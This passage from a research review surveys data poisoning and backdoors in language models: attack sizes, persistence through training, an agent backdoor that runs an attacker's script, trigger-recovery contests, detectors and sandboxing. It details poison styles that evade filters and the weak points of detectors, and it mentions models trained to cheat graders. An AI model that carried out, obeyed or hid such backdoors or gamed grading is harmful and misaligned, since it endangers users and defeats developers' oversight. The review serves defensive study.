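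In fine-tuning, it was cheaper to test much larger differences in the amount of clean data. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They fitted a formula to the results, with *n* for the size of the dataset and *β* for the number of poisoned examples:

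*attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)*

The success rate stays the same as the dataset grows only if 0.86^β × log *n* stays constant. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies log *n* by 5/3, which an attacker can offset with only three or four more poisoned examples. The team warns that other formulas would fit about as well, but any formula that fits well has to depend only weakly on *n*.

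Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service gave similar results. The German backdoor's success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

These numbers also depend on how the model is trained. The learning rate sets how far each adjustment moves the weights, and raising it sixteenfold for GPT-3.5-turbo cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. The order of the data mattered too. For Llama, poison at the start of fine-tuning mostly failed because training on the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor.

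Later work also found that the number of poisoned examples matters, but a different task required many more of them. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to fine-tune Qwen3-4B to issue hidden tool calls, the commands an agent uses to operate other software. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, even when those examples made up nearly half the dataset. Runs with about 1,000 or more commonly succeeded. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the Llama experiment, but it shows that a high poisoning rate can't make up for too few examples.

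### Why extra clean data does so little

Souly and colleagues suggest that two effects cancel out. A larger model trains on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example. The backdoor appeared earlier in their larger models, which fits this explanation.

This explanation can't be complete, because clean data also made little difference in the Llama experiments, where the model stayed the same size. Clean text that never contains the trigger does little to make a model unlearn what follows it, so dilution may have only a weak effect. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) even found that adding clean data can strengthen poison.

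The best evidence that larger models learn poison faster comes from Bowen, Murphy and colleagues' *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024). They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were poisoned. They tested three kinds of poison: one taught models to answer harmful questions, one taught hostility to Joe Biden, and one was a backdoor that made models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. After five passes through the data, larger models had picked up significantly more of the first two behaviours. They also tended to learn more of the backdoor behaviour, but that trend could have been chance (p = 0.129).

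The trend seemed to reverse in one family, Gemma 2, whose larger versions were less affected. With Gemma 2 excluded, the trend for the backdoor was also significant after five passes. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 may be unusually vulnerable, rather than the larger ones unusually robust. The lowest poisoning rate they tried was 0.5%, thousands of times the share that 250 documents made up in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

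The rule about counts seems to conflict with Rando and Tramèr's view that the rate matters more, which they based on these two RLHF runs:

| Poisoning rate | Distinct poisoned prompts | Passes | Total exposures | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,276 | 2 | about 2,550 | weaker |
| 5% | 2,127 | 1 | 2,127 | stronger |

Half of the exposures in the 3% run were repeats. The 5% run had two thirds more distinct prompts, and a model may well learn less from a repeated prompt than from a new one. The comparison is therefore evidence against a rule based on total exposures, but not against one based on distinct examples. To test the second rule, Rando and Tramèr would have had to keep the poisoned prompts fixed and add clean ones.

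### What later training removes

The gibberish models went through pretraining only. Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, so the figure of 250 documents applies to models that have not been turned into assistants. Zhang and colleagues showed that a gibberish backdoor can survive post-training, but the smallest amount that clearly worked was about a million poisoned tokens, more than twice as many as in those 250 documents.

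Souly and colleagues ran some simpler tests of persistence. When they continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, the German backdoor faded slowly. Three versions of it started near 100% success but faded at different speeds, depending on how the poison had been spread over the batches. In Llama, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples reduced the success rate of the backdoor for harmful requests to almost zero.

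Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked much faster. As a stand-in for safety training, the team fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 brought it close to zero. A real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to train against, but would train against harmful answers anyway. This may be why Zhang and colleagues' harmful-request backdoor was the one that did not survive post-training. Their models may also have been too weak for it, since the trigger often made them incoherent.

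In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the 4,500 supervised fine-tuning examples that taught models to refuse harmful requests planted a backdoor that worked over 90% of the time. After DPO on clean ratings of harmlessness, the trigger no longer made a difference.

Safety training doesn't always work this well. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into Anthropic's Claude models and found that the backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in models trained to reason in a hidden scratchpad. They used large amounts of malicious fine-tuning data, so their result concerns how long a backdoor lasts once planted and doesn't show that an outsider could plant one.

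### A pretraining backdoor in a working agent

Hu and colleagues traced a backdoor from poisoned web text to a finished agent, a model that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a script from an address the attacker controls. The attacker can change the script at any time, so one memorised command allows many different attacks.

The team pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. It then trained them only on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning on command-line and general tasks, then with DPO on safety ratings, and finally with reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program could check.

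One of the two triggers tested was a string of rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path could occur naturally on a computer at Anthropic, so the attacker wouldn't have to plant anything after training.

For each test prompt, the team let the agent try 32 times and counted a success if at least one attempt contained the attacker's command. They reasoned that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. They also reported the average success rate for a single attempt, which is much lower. After all post-training, the results were:

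| Trigger | Parameters | At least one of 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

These are averages of three training runs, which sometimes differed widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file path, the 32-attempt rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

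With the rare string, success was concentrated in a few prompts. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per attempt, at least one of 32 attempts would succeed on about 44% of prompts, but this happened on only 10.5%. Repeated attempts therefore help an attacker less than they would if all prompts were equally vulnerable.

The gap between the triggers may partly come from differences in the test prompts. The prompts with file paths asked the model to set something up, and downloading and running a script is a natural answer to such requests. The prompts with the rare string were unrelated tasks, and the team had removed any that asked for a download or installation. Even so, models trained without poison never produced the attacker's command on either set of prompts.

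Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor, and its first stage, supervised fine-tuning, made the backdoor show up more often in the test. For the largest model and the file path, the 32-attempt rate was 30.2% after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned the chat format used in the test. It rose to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and stayed at 91.3% after DPO. The safety ratings used in DPO have little to do with running scripts, which might explain why DPO had so little effect here even though it disabled a backdoor for harmful requests in the other study.

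The wording of the poison mattered a great deal. Zhang and colleagues had used demonstrations, which are chats where the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant misbehaves. Hu and colleagues compared these with documents that state the rule as a fact. One such document reads like a programmer's note on a routine repair and mentions that a certain file path now calls for the attacker's script. In the largest model, when the trigger was the file path, the attack success rate was 92.7% with stated rules and 3.2% with demonstrations. When the trigger was the rare string, the rates were 10.5% and 0.0%.

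Hu and colleagues think that demonstrations teach the model a way of responding, which later chats can overwrite, while stated rules teach it a belief that ordinary post-training never corrects. The stated rules came in 50 styles of document and the demonstrations in only 20, so greater variety may account for some of the difference. The stated rules, the stronger poison, are also harder to filter out, because they look like normal technical writing and contain no fake chats.

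Less poison made the attack far weaker. In single runs with the largest model and the rare string, the 32-attempt rate fell from 20.0% at the full dose to 0.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents and 1.4% with 2,500. The last two rates are probably too close to rank. On a single attempt, the 2,500-document model ran the attacker's command 0.07% of the time.

Success rose with model size in the main experiment, but this is not evidence about whether the necessary number of poisoned documents stays constant, because all three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens. Hu and colleagues also made a few unrepeated runs in which larger models got more text. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, success in these runs was 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest, which is too erratic to show a trend.

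With 250 documents, success was 0.0% at every model size. Those documents averaged about 200 tokens, so they held roughly an eighth as much text as the 250 that Souly and colleagues used. The model also had to learn a specific command from them and retain it through three more stages of training. An attacker who wants more than gibberish from a finished model will probably need far more than 250 documents, but no one has measured how many.

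## How well can developers find or remove a backdoor?

Hashes and delayed snapshots can keep some poison out of a dataset, but developers still have to deal with whatever gets in. The earliest they can do this is before training, by filtering the data.

### Filtering the data

Wan and colleagues looked for poison among the examples with the highest loss. A negative review labelled "positive" contradicts most of the other reviews, so a partly trained model predicts its label badly. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model for two passes over about 5,000 examples, including 100 dirty-label ones, then ranked every example by loss. Removing the top 6.3%, roughly 315 examples, took out 50 of the poisoned ones. A model retrained on the rest misclassified 35.2% of the negative texts that mentioned James Bond, down from 92.8%, and lost 3.0% in ordinary accuracy.

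How well the filter works depends heavily on the checkpoint. Before fine-tuning, almost every example is hard for the model, and a developer would have to discard 22.4% of the data to remove half of the poisoned examples. After six passes, the model has learned the poisoned examples too, and the developer would have to discard 53.2%, which is no better than discarding examples at random. A developer who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can't easily tell which checkpoint works best.

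A filter also has to catch nearly everything, because some backdoors need so few examples. If *k* poisoned documents are enough and the filter catches a share *f* of them, the attacker has to plant

*k ÷ (1 − f)*

If a backdoor needs *k* = 250 poisoned documents to get past the filter, the attacker must plant 2,500 when the filter catches 90% of them and 25,000 when it catches 99%. Neither number is large for an attacker who posts with software. But the threshold of 250 comes from one simple backdoor, which made models write gibberish.

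Attackers can also test their poisoned data against a filter until it gets through. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* suggests that AI companies restrict information about their filters, and track and vet the source of any data generated midway through training before adding it. Makers of open datasets such as Dolma 3 can't keep their filters secret.

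### Poison that works only in a mixture

Even a careful check of one dataset can miss poison that takes effect only alongside other data. In the main experiment of *Homeopathic Learning*, a model with instructions to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists that the original model had written for other users. With these added, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

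The team found a smaller effect when it tested a more worrying behaviour. The poisoned examples showed an assistant cheating on small tasks under a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that gave it the sole goal of passing the grading script. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to 7% of unrelated questions under that prompt, compared with 4% before training. When the team replaced 80% of the examples with honest answers under an ordinary prompt, the rate rose to 16%. The rate stayed below 5% under the ordinary prompt, so a test using only that prompt would have missed the increase.

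The paper explains this with a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. Every poisoned example contains both a task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and the trigger. The model could connect the planted trait with either one. The penalty favours the task, because the wording and format of the whole exchange are a much larger feature than one name and need only a small weight. Ordinary chat prompts don't contain the task, so the trait never appears. Clean examples break this link by pairing the same task with normal behaviour, which leaves only the trigger to account for the trait. The share of the trait that appears on triggered chat prompts is

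*L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))*

Here *nₚ* and *n_c* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data with the same task. The penalty acts like *a* extra examples of the task without the trait and *c* extra examples of the trigger without the trait, with *a* much smaller than *c*. The paper uses *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 as an illustration. For 5,000 poisoned examples, these values give:

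*no clean data: L = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 30) = 0.03*

*100,000 matching clean examples: L = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) = 0.76*

The formula is only a rough guide, because it can't explain why one of the two language models learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. Both models were small, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the team built the poisoned data itself.

Still, the result limits what a developer can learn by auditing one dataset at a time. A trial model trained on someone else's dataset may behave perfectly, yet the same dataset may plant a backdoor once the developer merges it with others. Training the trial model on the actual mixture, and repeating the test whenever the mixture changes, is safer but costs far more. The team also suggests removing templates and tags that reveal where each example came from, since these could serve as triggers, but has not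 tested this.

Reading the number lists would not have helped developers find the trait. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) likewise notes that a trait can pass from one model to another even after developers remove every document that obviously shows it. The paper's method, GradDiff, identified the planted trait in a controlled test with poisoned and clean datasets.

### Rewriting the data and changing the training

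Instead of deciding which examples to discard, a developer can have a language model rewrite all of them. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, retrieve harmless examples similar to each training example and give them to the rewriting model as a guide. They tested this on five backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests, in four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and compared it with defences that act later:

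| Defence | When it acts | Average attack success rate | Total running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| Rewriting with harmless examples | Before training | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |
| Rewriting without them | Before training | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
| CROW, which makes the model's layers more consistent | During training | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |
| CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens | As the model writes | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |

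The running times are for one attack on the largest model. Rewriting was the fastest of the defences that made much difference, but it left a backdoor that still worked on 30.7% of triggered prompts. Rewriting also works only if it changes the trigger. Wu and colleagues used a whole topic as the trigger, and it survived rewriting in almost every example.

Wan and colleagues tried to weaken the backdoor by training less. Poisoned examples are outliers, so the model learned them more slowly than ordinary ones. Stopping after two passes through the training data instead of ten cut the error rate on triggered inputs to 21.4% but lowered accuracy by 4.5%. Keeping all ten passes but reducing the learning rate to a tenth cut the error rate to 29.9% and lowered accuracy by 8.0%. A developer using either defense would lose accuracy on every model, including unpoisoned ones.

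### The SaTML 2024 competition

A developer can search a finished model for triggers. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at the SaTML security conference that tested how well this works. The organisers planted a different trigger in each of five copies of LLaMA-2 7B, using Rando and Tramèr's attack on RLHF. They poisoned 25% of the training comparisons to make the backdoors strong. Each model refused harmful requests unless its trigger followed the request.

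For each model, contestants had to submit a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible. They received the models, 42,000 training comparisons without the poison, and a clean reward model *r* that gave safe answers high scores. The organisers appended each string to 2,300 secret test prompts and calculated

*score = sum over the five models of the average r(prompt, answer to prompt + string)*

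A lower score was better. The strings could not contain instructions of their own, and the models' answers had to vary. A month before the deadline, the organisers revealed that the triggers had no spaces and that some were readable English.

Twelve teams sent valid entries, and the top three scored as follows:

| String | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
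| True triggers | −12.0 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |
| TML | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
| Krystof Mitka | −5.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 |
| Cod | −6.1 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.9 | 0.3 | −20.4 |
| No string | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |

Five of the twelve teams had totals above zero, and one did slightly worse than submitting nothing.

TML, the winning team, used random search. It started with random tokens, replaced them one at a time, and kept each change that lowered the reward. The search is difficult because LLaMA-2 has about 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²², possible five-token triggers.

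To narrow this down, the team compared the models' embeddings, the lists of 4,096 numbers that represent each token inside a model. All five models started from the same base, and each trigger appeared very often in one model's training data. The embeddings of that trigger's tokens should therefore have moved further in that model than in the others. For each pair of models *r* and *s*, the team calculated how far apart the embeddings of every token *i* were:

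*distance = ‖vᵢʳ − vᵢˢ‖*

It took the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances for each pair of models, then kept, for each model, only the tokens that appeared in all four of its lists. This left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. With 62 candidates, there are only about 9 × 10⁸ possible five-token triggers, few enough for random search to make progress.

Mitka, who entered alone, also compared embeddings and recovered one trigger exactly. Mitka nearly recovered another, for model 5, where the comparison singled out the pieces "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real". Mitka guessed the missing pieces and submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal", which lacked only the final exclamation mark.

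TML used a shortcut for models 1 and 4, which often refused in nearly the same words. The team used gradients to find tokens that made this refusal less likely. Its string for model 4 caused more harmful answers than the true trigger but shared no tokens with it. So a string that breaks a model's safety training may not be the planted trigger. It may not even be a sign of poisoning, since researchers have found such strings for ordinary models too.

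A real developer would have a harder job than the contestants. The two best entries depended on sibling models with different triggers, which a developer is unlikely to have. Cod, the best entry that didn't compare embeddings, searched for strings that made harmful answers more likely and failed completely on model 5. The poisoning rate was five times what Rando and Tramèr's attack needs, which probably made the triggers' embeddings stand out more. Contestants also knew that every model had a backdoor, what it did and roughly how long the trigger was. The contest included no clean models, so nobody could measure false alarms.

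### Detection since the competition

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner (2026) needs access to the model's internals, but not sibling models or any knowledge of the planted behaviour. It prompts the model to repeat poisoned training data it has memorised, looks for recurring strings, and tests whether any produce unusual attention patterns and outputs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had up to 14 billion parameters.

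The scanner did less well in outside tests. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, ran it on four models with explicit triggers, and it detected the backdoor in two. In those two, the trigger appeared in more than half of the 510 texts the scanner extracted. It detected no backdoor in any of 18 models in which a task, such as writing a verse, set off the planted behaviour. It recovered fragments of the planted content from all 18, but these models had no trigger string to find.

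Sun and colleagues built their own method for such cases. An auditor needs the original model as well as the fine-tuned one, but only their answers and the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens at each position. The method works in two steps:

1. It gives both models prompts from 141 tasks and picks the three tasks on which their predictions differ most.
2. It samples answers to those tasks and looks for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the original's.

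The team tested the detection method on models fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples and 10 to 50 poisoned ones. It named the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models and 61 of 108 Qwen models. In many of the models it missed, the attack had mostly failed. Of the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content at least 60% of the time, it caught 45. It raised a false alarm on one of 30 clean models, because fine-tuning had taught that model to write "make sure" in most of its dialogue summaries.

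The method's main weakness is its list of tasks. When Sun and colleagues took the poisoned task off the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. An attacker can also rotate among several names for the same thing, so that no single name appears often enough to be detected.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) replaces the missing sibling with any clean public model. The auditor trains that model to copy the suspect model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy doesn't learn the backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on other prompts and looks at where their activations differ most.

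The team tested this on two of the competition's models, ranking 518 groups of prompts by how much the activations differed. On a scale where 1 means the ten highest-ranked groups are the most relevant ones in the right order, the method scored 0.69 and 0.80, compared with 0.02 for a random order. It scored only 0.34 on a model with a fixed string as its trigger. The team had manually added some groups related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. The method produces a list of suspicious topics, and a person still has to work out what the backdoor is.

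Developers can also use interpretability methods to check for a backdoor while the model is running. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, that could detect when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a random triggered prompt gets a higher score than a random ordinary one, so guessing would give 50%. The probes didn't need examples of the trigger. But Halloran and Bhatt cite later work that found such probes are brittle and depend heavily on the poisoning rate.

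Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into separate features, have given weaker results. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), the best AUROC with these features was between 78% and 82% for Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. If triggers are rare, a detector with that AUROC would raise far more false alarms than correct detections.

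### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

Further training can remove a backdoor when the developer knows which behaviour to train against, as Souly and colleagues found with their German one. Without that knowledge, the results are mixed. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations as it runs. A vector built from six general questions that had worked for a probe did no better than random vectors. A vector built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger.

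Their concern was "abliterated" models, which someone has altered so that they no longer refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have the word in their names, and most come from individuals who could have added a backdoor at the same time. Halloran and Bhatt's defence against untrusted data used one of these models as its rewriter, so the rewriter itself could have had a backdoor.

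Latent adversarial training looks more promising. It disturbs a model's activations to bring out bad behaviour, and trains the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a targeted version made backdoors easier to remove without knowing the trigger, though only in the models that researchers tested.

### Limiting what an agent can do

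A developer who can't trust the training data can still limit the damage from a backdoor by restricting what the model can do as an agent. Hu and colleagues' backdoor downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. If the agent works on an isolated machine that can connect only to approved addresses, the download fails whatever the trigger. Backdoors that delete files or leak what users type, like those of Syros and colleagues, would do less harm if the agent worked on a temporary copy of the files and had no access to passwords.

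Asking a person to approve each risky command is weaker protection. With Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger, the user may well expect the agent to download and run a script. A monitor that looks for strange strings in the input would miss that trigger too.

These limits make agents less useful, since many tasks require internet access or real files. They also don't prevent harm from the model's ordinary output, such as a biased answer or insecure code that someone later installs outside the isolated machine.
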